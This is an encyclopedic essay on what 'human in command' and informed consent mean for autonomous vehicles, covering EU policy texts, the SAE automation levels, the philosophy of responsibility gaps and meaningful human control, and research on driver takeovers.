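# Human command of autonomous vehicles, and consent to using and meeting them

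## What "human in command" and "voluntary and informed" mean

An autonomous vehicle is a machine that moves itself through a space it shares with people and chooses its own path. The term covers cars, taxis, trucks, delivery robots and robot vacuum cleaners. A driverless taxi may carry a passenger across a city, and a robot vacuum cleaner may cross a living room while its owner is at work, with nobody watching either of them steer. The taxi weighs about two tonnes and passes strangers at every crossing, while the vacuum cleaner weighs a few kilograms and mostly encounters furniture.

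Some ethicists, public bodies and trade unions hold that a human should always be in command of autonomous vehicles, and that people should deal with them only by voluntary and informed choice. Each phrase has more than one meaning in the documents that popularized it, so whether a driverless taxi meets either requirement can depend on which meaning is used.

### Where "human in command" comes from

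The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body in which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups comment on EU policy, did much to establish the phrase "human in command" in European policy. The founding text is the EESC's opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on its own initiative on 31 May 2017. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member from the Workers' Group, prepared the text as rapporteur.

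The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch draft that went to the plenary, recommends in one sentence a human-in-command approach in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. Near the end, the draft repeats the sentence but says that people will *be able to* keep control. The variation was probably not meant to change the meaning. Still, a person who can take control of a machine may not be exercising any, and much of the disagreement about driverless cars concerns that difference.

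The drafters were hardly thinking of self-driving cars, which appear in the draft as one entry in a list of AI applications. The control sentence appears for the second time at the end of a passage on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities), just after a mention of experts who want a "kill switch" for a runaway system. Elsewhere the draft applies "human-in-command" to employees, who it says should help develop the systems they work with so that they keep enough autonomy and control in their jobs.

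Muller gave the phrase a wider sense when the Committee presented the opinion. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she repeated that people must retain control "at all times" and added that humans should also be "in command of if, when and how AI is used". Her examples were choices for a whole society: whether we want AI to perform certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions, and whether we accept AI that may endanger our safety, privacy or autonomy. So from the start the principle covered both control of a running machine and the decision to run it at all.

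The 2017 draft also calls for someone to determine which decisions people may leave to AI, and when human intervention is desirable or required. This request fits the second part better than the first, because sorting decisions this way would be pointless if a human had to be able to step into every one. Muller took a similar position four years later, when the EESC's *AI in Europe* described human-in-command as the approach underlying all the Committee's work on AI. She defended it by pointing to decisions with a moral component or serious legal and social effects, and named policing, the courts, social services, housing, finance, education and labour regulation, but not driving.

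The phrase has been easy to adopt because it is broad. The EESC reported that when it passed an opinion on AI at work by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, its Employers' Group tabled a counter-opinion, and members of that group also invoked the human-in-command principle. The principle settles little in such a dispute until somebody spells out what it requires.

### The Committee's position on driverless vehicles

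In 2019 the Committee applied the principle to driverless vehicles, though not consistently. At a conference in Helsinki on 21 November, according to a statement carried by the news site European Interest, it said that driverless vehicles have benefits for safety and services but raise concerns, and concluded that the human-in-command principle "should always be upheld". It then gave the formula about control at all times. Read literally, that formula would rule out any car that travels with nobody able to take over the driving.

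Three weeks earlier, the EESC had adopted a longer text, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. In it, the EESC holds that people must keep the freedom to decide differently from an AI system, and that employers must train workers to stop machines in an emergency. An appendix by the EESC's Consultative Commission on Industrial Change deals only with cars. For cars with a driver, the commission stresses that the driver can easily switch off the assistance systems in extreme weather, unusual traffic or off-road, and so retain control.

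The appendix has no matching demand for cars without a driver. Instead, the commission asks that driverless transport be "almost 100% secure" and as safe as trains and aviation, and it suggests that such cars might start only on motorways, where traffic is simpler. It also wants clear rules that make the humans or companies in charge responsible for failures. Relying on safety and accountability instead of a driver is coherent, and arguably the better considered of the two positions, but it is hard to reconcile with control over the machine at all times.

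### Three kinds of oversight, applied to one taxi

More exact terms appeared between the Committee's first opinion and its Helsinki statement. On 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed the year before, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019). The guidelines distinguish three ways to achieve human oversight.

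A human is *in the loop* when he or she can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. An automated car revises its planned path several times a second, faster than a person can notice a hazard and move a foot, so nobody could review each revision. Under a looser reading, a person need only be able to override the car whenever he or she sees fit. Even then, the company must put an employee in the driver's seat, or at a remote set of controls with a live view of the road, for every taxi on every trip. The expert group remarked that intervention in every cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and it did not present having a human in the loop as the ideal against which other approaches fall short.

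A human is *on the loop* when they can intervene during the system's design and they monitor it in operation. The taxi company's engineers would meet this definition if they decided, for instance, how slowly the car approaches a zebra crossing, monitored the fleet for faults, and changed the software when they found one. Nobody would need to be able to steer the car during a trip.

Under the expert group's definition, humans are *in command* when they oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. A company exercises command when it keeps its taxis off the road in snow. A regulator does so by granting or suspending a permit, and a passenger has a little command too, exercised by taking the bus instead. Command *may* include the power to override the system, but it doesn't have to. A taxi without a steering wheel can therefore have humans in command under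 this definition but would fail the Helsinki statement, which uses the same term.

Command in the expert group's sense can be quite ordinary. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner sets its schedule, shuts the bedroom door and lifts the machine off the floor when it becomes a nuisance. No human is in the loop at any point, and few people would think one should be. The expert group did hold, however, that less oversight calls for more testing.

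All three definitions concern what humans are able to do, but do not specify which human must be able to do it. With the vacuum cleaner, one person holds all the relevant powers. The passenger, the company and the authorities each hold some of the powers over the taxi, and they may want different things. The definitions also do not cover whether the human understands the machine and answers for its conduct, which philosophers discuss as "meaningful human control".

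### What the vehicle does and what is left to the person

Engineers and regulators divide the work of driving using a scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale's six levels.

| Level | Name | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | What happens at the system's limits |
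|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | The person is driving already |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person, with help in either steering or speed | Person | The person corrects |
| 2 | Partial | System | Person | The person corrects, without waiting for a warning |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | The system requests a takeover and the person drives |
| 4 | High | System, within set conditions | System | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop |
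| 5 | Full | System, wherever a person could drive | System | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop |

The largest change for the person comes between levels 2 and 3. The person must supervise the whole time up to level 2, but from level 3 may look away while the system is driving. A product's name can be a poor guide to its level. Tesla, for example, has sold a level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving". The driverless taxis now in service are at level 4, and no vehicle had reached level 5 by late 2025.

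The *operating conditions* of a system (technically, its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. They can be narrow. Until January 2026 Mercedes-Benz offered a level 3 system that worked only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles per hour. For a driverless taxi, they may be the streets of one city. Setting the limits of these conditions is an act of command in the broad sense, because people decide them before the car sets off.

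In a *takeover*, control passes from the system to a person. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an explanation by a car industry association, describes a level 3 system for dense, slow traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the system alerts the driver early enough for them to resume driving. A snowstorm may also trigger the alert. Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's table of the SAE roles, sets out the sequence. When the system detects that it is about to leave its operating conditions, or that a fault affects its driving, it issues a "timely" request to the person and disengages "an appropriate time" afterwards. If the driver asks for control, it disengages at once. The entry does not give the interval between request and disengagement in seconds, but the safety of a level 3 car depends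 on the driver having enough time to take over.

A *safe stop*, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", is the state a vehicle brings itself to when it cannot go on. The vehicle may pull over or, in bad cases, halt in the lane. At level 4 the system must do this without help, which is why the vehicle can travel with nobody at the wheel. The SAE scale does not require a human driver at level 4, within the operating conditions, but does not forbid one either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation goes further than the scale, saying that at level 4 the driver "is not allowed to intervene".

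SAE International defines each level, from 0 to 5, by the role that the design expects of the person, whatever the person actually does, so the scale does not measure human command. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* makes the same point: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A level 2 car therefore nominally has a human in the loop even when that person is reading messages. The standard's deprecated terms include "autonomous", "self-driving" and "control", the central word in the Committee's formula.

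The Committee's texts leave a gap at level 4 of the scale. Level 4 taxis are the only driverless cars that carry paying passengers today, but neither of the Committee's two sets of rules fits them. The appendix on cars places levels 1 to 4 together under "semi-automatic driving (with driver)", so it counts these taxis among the cars whose driver can switch the system off. The EESC's *Connected and automated mobility (Communication)* reserves the word "driverless" for level 5.

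### What makes a choice voluntary and informed

The second requirement comes from medicine and research on human subjects, where it is called informed consent. It has four elements. The first is information, which means somebody has told the person the relevant facts, such as that software does the driving, where it works and what it handles badly. The second is understanding, which is separate because a buyer can receive a long manual and take in none of it. The third is competence, the ability to weigh such a choice. A four-year-old in the back seat lacks it, so a parent decides. The fourth is freedom to refuse, which depends on the alternatives. A passenger who can hail a human-driven cab for a similar price is free to refuse the driverless one, but somebody stranded at night in a town with no other service is much less free.

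Under the expert group's guidelines, users should have the knowledge and tools to make informed decisions about AI systems. According to the European Commission's summary, people need to know that they are interacting with an AI system and to learn about its capabilities and limitations. The guidelines also provide for an option to deal with a human instead, but only where fundamental rights require it, which falls well short of a general right to avoid machines. This option is easier to apply to a taxi passenger, who can decline the ride, than to a passing pedestrian, who is offered no service.

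The Committee's own texts focus on information. In its 2019 opinion, the EESC wants consumers to know when the products they buy contain AI, and to be told the limits and risks of systems whose workings nobody can explain. The appendix calls for clear information when people buy or rent a car or use car-sharing. The 2017 draft mentions informed consent and freedom of choice by name, but in a passage about people who hand over personal data. None of these passages gives a person near a machine the right to refuse its presence.

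Muller's remark about accepting AI that may endanger our safety points to another kind of agreement, in which "we" are a society deciding together through elections, regulators and public debate. A society can collectively authorise something to which some of its members do not consent. If a city council admits driverless taxis by a large majority, a cyclist who voted against them will still meet them on the road. That majority is enough if the requirement is collective authorisation, but it does not answer the cyclist's complaint if the requirement is individual consent.

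### A strong and a weak form of each requirement

Both requirements therefore need to be stated in two forms. The strong command requirement is that a human must be able to intervene whenever the vehicle is moving. The strong consent requirement is that nobody may be exposed to the vehicle without having agreed individually, with all four elements of consent in place.

Under the weak forms, humans must decide whether, when and how to use the vehicle, and must be able to stop its use. The people who ride in it or own it must choose freely and know the relevant facts, and the public, through its authorities, must authorise the vehicle's presence among everyone else. Stopping its use might mean that a passenger presses a button to end the trip within a minute, or that an order takes a whole fleet off the streets by the next day.

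A person can support one requirement strongly and the other weakly. For example, a city that requires a safety driver in every automated taxi but never asks pedestrians for their consent has strong command and weak consent. A private test track has strong consent and weak command if it admits only volunteers but runs its cars with nobody able to intervene during a lap.

A driverless taxi fails the strong command requirement whenever nobody on board or at a distance can take over. It fails the strong consent requirement at the first crossing where it meets people who have not agreed to its presence. A robot vacuum cleaner running alone in a flat also fails the strong command requirement, and it fails the strong consent requirement once it runs around a guest whom nobody asked. The vacuum cleaner easily meets the weak forms of both requirements, but the taxi meets them only if the company can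 halt its cars, the regulator can and would withdraw the permit, and the passenger knows what is driving and has another way home.

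## Why a human should be in command

The case for a human in command rests mainly on responsibility and self-determination. Some people fear that a driverless car will kill somebody and nobody will answer for it, while others object to machines making decisions that belong to humans, even if no one gets hurt. Both concerns are reasonable, but how much command they justify is less clear, because a person can share either one without believing that a human must always be able to brake the car.

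### The responsibility argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- When an autonomous vehicle does serious harm, someone must answer for it.
- Only a person who had control of the vehicle can fairly answer.
- Unless a human is in command of the vehicle, nobody has control of it.
- Therefore, a human must be in command.

Much of the reasoning comes from the debate about weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a killing by an autonomous weapon. The programmers cannot fully predict what it will do, the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine its actions, and there is no point in punishing a machine that cannot suffer. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, meaning that harm has occurred and no human can fairly be held responsible for it.

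In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) describes similar reasoning about cars by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. They would spare manufacturers, because heavy liability might discourage them from developing a beneficial technology. They would also spare the individual user, because accidents will be too rare for anyone to stay alert for them, and a user whose car hits somebody has taken the same risk as every other user and merely had worse luck. Instead, they would make all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax.

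This would cover the hospital bills but might not satisfy the victim's family. John Danaher, another philosopher, predicts a "retribution gap", in which people badly want somebody punished but nobody deserves to be.

"Answering" for harm can therefore mean several things. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, any of which can be missing. *Culpability* is deserving blame. *Moral accountability* is the capacity to understand how a system one is part of behaves and explain it to others, and *public accountability* is the same capacity in officials who must explain themselves to a public body. *Active responsibility* is the capacity to meet one's obligations before anything goes wrong. It is perhaps the best reason to accept that someone must answer for harm, since an engineer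 who expects to explain a crash has a motive to prevent it.

The premise that only a person with control can answer for harm fails for compensation, but it has real force for blame. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for harm it caused even if nobody there was careless. An employer usually has to pay when its delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist on the job, even though the employer wasn't driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal kind of control. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and they warn that holding someone responsible without these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

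Even blame does not require control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink. Nyholm gives the example of a person who knowingly runs a dangerous machine governed by a randomising algorithm. The person cannot predict or control what the machine does, but must still answer for choosing to use it.

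Nyholm mainly argues that a car that drives itself is still under human control. The car pursues a destination, adjusts to its surroundings and follows traffic rules, but it does so under the authority of people who can stop or alter it. It cannot discuss its reasons or take responsibility. In these respects it resembles a small child. A child who plays with its toys while a parent watches is acting independently. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves, and watches and corrects it, Nyholm holds that the two are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, the adult is responsible for the robbery because the adult started and supervised it. Nyholm thinks the car is like the child with the rake, because people set its goals and supervise how it pursues them.

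The people responsible vary from case to case. In February 2016 one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google wrote, "We clearly bear some responsibility". Three months later a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds Tesla's position sensible when a driver supervises the car and would step in, and Google's position sensible when the makers monitor the car's performance and keep updating it.

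For other cases, Nyholm proposes asking who supervises the vehicle, who can start, take over or stop it, whose preferences set its driving style, who can best observe its behaviour, and who understands, at least in outline, how it works. For a driverless taxi, the answer to nearly all these questions is the company, though the passenger chooses the destination and may be able to end the ride. A privately owned car is a harder case because the owner sets the goal and the manufacturer determines how the car pursues it. Nyholm leaves open how they should share responsibility.

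One could object to Nyholm that correcting the software after a crash gives a company control only over how its cars will behave in future. The company controlled the car that crashed indirectly, through decisions about design and deployment. Indirect control seems enough to make the company answerable for the crash, provided that somebody there understood the car's behaviour and had the power to keep it off the road. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise with machines that people can no longer stop or update.

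The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "in command". If it means being able to intervene whenever the car is moving, the premise that nobody has control without such a person is false, because designers, companies and regulators have some control. If it means deciding whether, when and how to use the car, the premise is much more plausible, but the conclusion is then only the weak requirement.

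Insisting on the strong requirement can even make matters worse. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a driver who takes the blame for something they could not control. If the employee in the driver's seat cannot in practice react in time, the requirement gives the company someone to blame without giving anyone more control.

### Deciding what to delegate

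The self-determination argument starts from the claim that people are entitled to run their own lives, and so to decide which tasks to hand over to machines. A machine that acts without human command takes some of those decisions away from them, so humans should remain in command.

But handing over a task is itself a decision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, observe that a person who takes a train or a taxi plans to reach a certain place at a certain time without forming any intention about route or speed. A train passenger could not act on such an intention anyway, yet few people regard train travel as a loss of self-determination. A blind woman who takes a driverless taxi to her sister's house every Friday has more command over her week than she would without it. A rule that somebody in the car must be able to take over the driving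 would force her to find a companion, and so restrict the self-determination it was meant to protect.

Delegation counts as command only if the person delegating knows roughly what they are handing over, was free to decline, and can take the task back. A passenger in a car that will not stop before its destination has given up command for the length of the trip, even if they got in freely. This argument is a good reason to give passengers a button that ends the ride, but only a weak reason to give them a steering wheel.

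The appeal to self-determination comes closest to supporting the strong requirement when a machine overrules its user. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe such a car, though they don't recommend it. In their example, John is heading home late on autopilot when his car comes upon a wreck. He doesn't feel like helping, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services, and a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and offer help. John has plainly lost some self-determination, which a manual override would restore. But he has lost it to legislators who imposed a duty to rescue, so humans are still in command, and the people in the wreck have a claim too.

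Deferring to the user is easier to defend when nobody else has such an urgent claim, though it is not always comfortable. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) describes a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski still doubts that the car should refuse.

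In the democratic version of the argument, the public should decide whether driverless vehicles may run, where, and on what terms, because roads are public and a passenger who delegates the driving to a taxi also exposes cyclists who made no such choice. A council might keep delivery robots off narrow pavements, or a regulator might confine taxis to a few districts and withdraw the permit if they block ambulances. Neither measure needs a human in the vehicle, but the public could also vote to put a safety driver in every car. The argument leaves the choice between strong and weak command to the public.

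Santoni de Sio and colleagues connect this broad kind of control to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and to later work on whether innovation follows values that people have endorsed in open, democratic debate. Collingridge is known for the dilemma that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. This is a reason to give driverless vehicles permits that start small and expire. Officials must also understand the vehicles well enough to explain their decisions. If they can only repeat what the company told them, there is no public accountability, even if the permit is in order.

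It is also unclear which public should decide. A national or state government may license taxis that a city does not want on its streets, and both governments can claim a democratic mandate.

### Tracking and tracing

The theory of *meaningful human control* is the most developed account of what control should mean for autonomous vehicles. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where a common approach was to require an operator somewhere in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) recounts that critics found this requirement too loose because the operator often has incomplete information and little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes.

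Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, so their decision process does not respond to reasons in the required way. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well enough, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to people acting through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions.

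*Tracking* requires that the system demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the humans and the outcome. Under a test drawn from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, the car must be such that it would register a cyclist if one were ahead and would not if none were, across a wide range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that identified cyclists by their helmets would have the same fault, which might go unnoticed until the car encountered a cyclist without a helmet.

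Tracking requires a car both to register the facts and to vary its behaviour with the reasons people have. A car that detects every cyclist but passes within a hand's breadth of each one does not track anybody's reason for wanting cyclists detected.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a case in which nobody meets this condition. A manufacturer knows the limits of its driving system but shifts responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates what the car can do. The condition fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the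 sense of responsibility.

Unlike the strong command requirement, the theory does not require anyone to be able to intervene at every moment. The design of the road can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Such control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

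Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. Intentions to brake or steer are the nearest. Plans, such as overtaking a lorry or getting home by six, are further away, and traffic laws and the values behind them are further still. Distant reasons tend to be more general, and they affect the vehicle through nearer ones. Drivers typically hold the near reasons and governments the distant ones. Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, so a vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command 14 minutes late is still responding to a near reason.

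To show how a designer could use the scale, they offer a policy with two rules:

- Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
- Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. Her car lets her, until it detects a wreck in her lane and swerves around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicted with her longer-term plan to get home safely. They acknowledge that having the car override her puts safety and public rules ahead of individual freedom, and that a designer could choose a different policy.

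The scale also helps explain what was wrong in the 2016 Tesla crash. The car responded to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed had he braked, but not to his more distant intention of arriving alive. When he ignored its warnings, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, but Tesla had not designed it to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control. This runs against the intuition behind the strong requirement, but it is hard to dispute in this case.

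### A car behind a cyclist

Everyday driving is a good test of the theory. For his doctoral thesis at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) showed 18 experts a short video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with solid double yellow lines that forbid crossing. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight.

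At least three people have reasons that count. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the car, and the policymaker who had the lines painted wants everyone to stay in lane. Suryana asked the experts to rank the three. One refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. Twelve of the other 17 put the cyclist first, and five put the policymaker first. Ten put the passenger last.

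The ranking did not settle what the car should do. Several experts thought it should cross the line, because a car trailing behind a cyclist causes stress, holds up traffic and may tempt other drivers into something worse. Only one, the expert with a background in law, said it should stay behind. Experts cited safety for both options. Some expected the passenger to lose patience, take the wheel and overtake.

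Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. The car should obey the law by default and may break it only if safety is fully maintained and obeying would endanger vulnerable people or harm a shared interest. Breaking the law must also serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car, so a passenger's meeting does not justify it. These are the views of 18 experts, mostly from Western countries, not a public mandate for breaking traffic law.

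Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules can support either staying behind the cyclist or crossing the yellow line. The passenger's plan conflicts with traffic law, which is more distant, so the car stays behind. But the protection of life is more distant still, so it takes priority over the yellow line if trailing the cyclist really is dangerous. The car might also drop back thirty metres, which would respect both the cyclist and the law but delay the passenger and the drivers behind. Somebody has to decide how much delay is too much, because the scale does not set a limit.

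Now suppose the car crosses the line and hits a motorcyclist coming around a bend. If the company's engineers wrote a rule allowing the manoeuvre, and a safety manager who understood the risk approved it, they are responsible. A regulator who knowingly allowed the rule shares that responsibility. The taxi passenger does not, because he neither knew about the rule nor had any say in it. If he had taken the wheel, he would have been responsible as the driver.

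The troubling case is a car that learned to cross solid lines from recordings of human drivers, when nobody at the company knew this or was in a position to know. Strict liability may still require the company to pay the motorcyclist, but tracing fails because nobody understood what the car would do. This is where the theory most clearly adds something to a rule about compensation, because tracing would have required the company to find out how its cars treat solid lines before releasing them, and to make someone responsible for what it found.

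### Whether anyone can measure or build it

A common objection is that tracking and tracing are too vague to measure. Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede that both will always have a qualitative element, but they offer a method for scoring tracing that Simeon Calvert and others devised in 2019. An assessor rates each person involved on a six-point scale for how far they exert operational control, are involved, understand the system, and understand their own moral responsibility for it. For each of these four aspects, the assessor takes the highest score anyone received. The lowest of those four scores is the result.

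As described, the method can give a high score even when knowledge and responsibility are split between people, which tracing is supposed to rule out. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 1 for moral responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. If somebody also scores 5 on each of the other two aspects, the final score is 5. An assessor could fix this by taking the lower of these two scores for each person, then using the best person's result. Here that would be 1, because neither person scores well on both. The ratings would still be a matter of judgement.

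Suryana tries to build tracking into the car itself. His design adds a supervisor to ordinary planning software. The supervisor scores how well the car's behavior satisfies each person's reasons, from 0 to 1 (full satisfaction). The cyclist's score reflects safety and comfort, the policymaker's reflects compliance with the rules, and the driver's reflects progress. Each score falls steeply once the car's behavior passes a certain point, because people's sense of risk tends to change abruptly. The car looks for the path that minimizes a cost function while being physically drivable, avoiding collisions, and keeping every score at or above a set threshold. If a score drops too low, the supervisor triggers a new plan, and the scores show whose reasons prompted it.

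Suryana tested the supervisor in simulated overtaking and found that it could help a car balance safety, efficiency and rules. This improves on a purely philosophical account because engineers can inspect the numbers and argue about them. But somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and there may be no path that meets them all. If staying behind the cyclist pushes the driver's score below its threshold and crossing the line pushes the policymaker's score below its threshold, the problem as Suryana states it has no solution until someone relaxes a threshold. People exercise command by making these choices, long before the car meets the cyclist.

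Measuring control in a finished car is harder still. In driving-simulator experiments, Suryana found that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. One proposition accompanying Suryana's thesis is that nobody will ever hear the sentence "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

Kozlovski raises a problem that more data would not solve. Even when all the reasons are known, they often do not single out one best action. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better but that they are not exactly equal. There may be no common unit for weighing them. Kozlovski argues that assigning each reason a value on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale would mean inventing such a unit. This is slightly unfair to them, because they intended the scale to show only relative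 position. But an ordering still has to put one reason ahead of another, and how close a reason is to the act of steering is poor evidence of its importance. The objection applies more directly to Suryana's scores, which put a cyclist's unease and a driver's lateness on the same numerical scale.

One remedy Kozlovski considers is for the system to detect such cases and refer them to a human. That could work for a hiring decision but is much less practical in a car travelling at fifty kilometres an hour. Another is to commit to one of the acceptable options. For example, a company or regulator could decide in advance that cars will wait behind cyclists for up to two minutes, publish the rule and take responsibility for it. There would be no decisive reason to choose two minutes rather than three, but people would at least know who chose the limit.

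### Whether "control" becomes too wide

The theory allows designers, companies, legislators and even a whole society to count as controllers. A sceptic may object that, with so many controllers, every machine is under control and the word excludes nothing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make a similar complaint about an older model from traffic psychology, under which a person could count as in control of a car just because it follows their general plans. They warn that such a person may be holding "very loose reins". A legislator has even less control over a particular taxi than that person has over the car.

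They reply that influence alone is not enough. The vehicle must respond to the relevant reasons, and an identifiable person must understand it and accept responsibility for it. Many systems would fail that test, including the car that taught itself to cross solid lines. Control also comes in degrees, so a legislator can have a little and a fleet's safety manager a lot. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not determine how much control a person needs before they can fairly be blamed, which is where a court would most want help.

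The defence succeeds against the charge that everything counts as control, but it leaves out the power to stop the system, which ordinary speakers would include. The 2018 definition of tracing requires a person who understands the system, but does not explicitly require anyone who can stop it. An engineer could understand a fleet perfectly and accept all the blame for it, yet have no way to call it back. Suryana attributes a stricter version to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which at least one human stays within the vehicle's control loop and can intervene when necessary. If that human must follow each trip closely, this version could bring back the strong command requirement and rule out most driverless taxis. The weak requirement falls between the two versions, because someone must be able to halt the vehicles but nobody has to watch each one.

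## A human on board who can take over

The most literal way to meet the strong command requirement is to put a person in the vehicle within reach of a steering wheel and pedals. That person may be the driver of a level 2 car, the user of a level 3 car or the paid safety driver of a test car. Any of them can override the machine in principle, but they may have only a few seconds to do so.

### A takeover, step by step

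Suppose a level 3 car is doing 100 km/h on a motorway while its user reads the news on a phone, and a broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead. Avoiding a collision takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The car has to detect that the user must take over and alert them. The user has to look up, understand the scene and act, and the car then has to slow down or change course before it reaches the lorry.

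The car may not recognise the problem, in which case it cannot warn anybody about it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed recordings from 364 drivers of level 2 cars and examined 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger. In 323 of them the car was closing fast on a vehicle in its lane. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match the video. Wang and Zhou could not tell which component was at fault.

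The alert may also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars at the limits of their lane keeping. On average, one car alerted the driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the alert used sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few experiments had made that comparison.

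The user then has to look up and free their hands. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover, according to Zhang and colleagues, and starting with closed eyes added 1.19 seconds. Sleep also affects driving after the takeover. In a simulator study, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*) let 24 people sleep while the car drove, then gave them 30 seconds to take over. Those the alert woke from deeper sleep made more errors in the drive that followed. Their hearts beat faster, but their brain activity still showed signs of sleep.

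Understanding the scene is probably the hardest step. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) simulated a takeover that shows why. The car is travelling at 110 km/h when the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary one eight seconds away. Two faster cars are approaching from behind in the left-hand lane, and three seconds after the alert the nearer one enters the driver's blind spot. A driver who spends those three seconds putting down a book and finding the pedals may then steer into a car they never saw. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of participants hit another vehicle.

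Schnebelen and colleagues found that drivers were better at taking over if they had a good memory for positions, could follow a moving target by hand and drove more kilometres a year. Oddly, drivers who were better at suppressing distractions were more likely to crash. The researchers suspect that these drivers concentrated too closely on the text they were reading.

Grabbing the wheel is poor evidence that a driver is in control. Schnebelen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a harder secondary task didn't change how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but made their driving worse after the takeover.

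Even a sensible response takes time to have an effect. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

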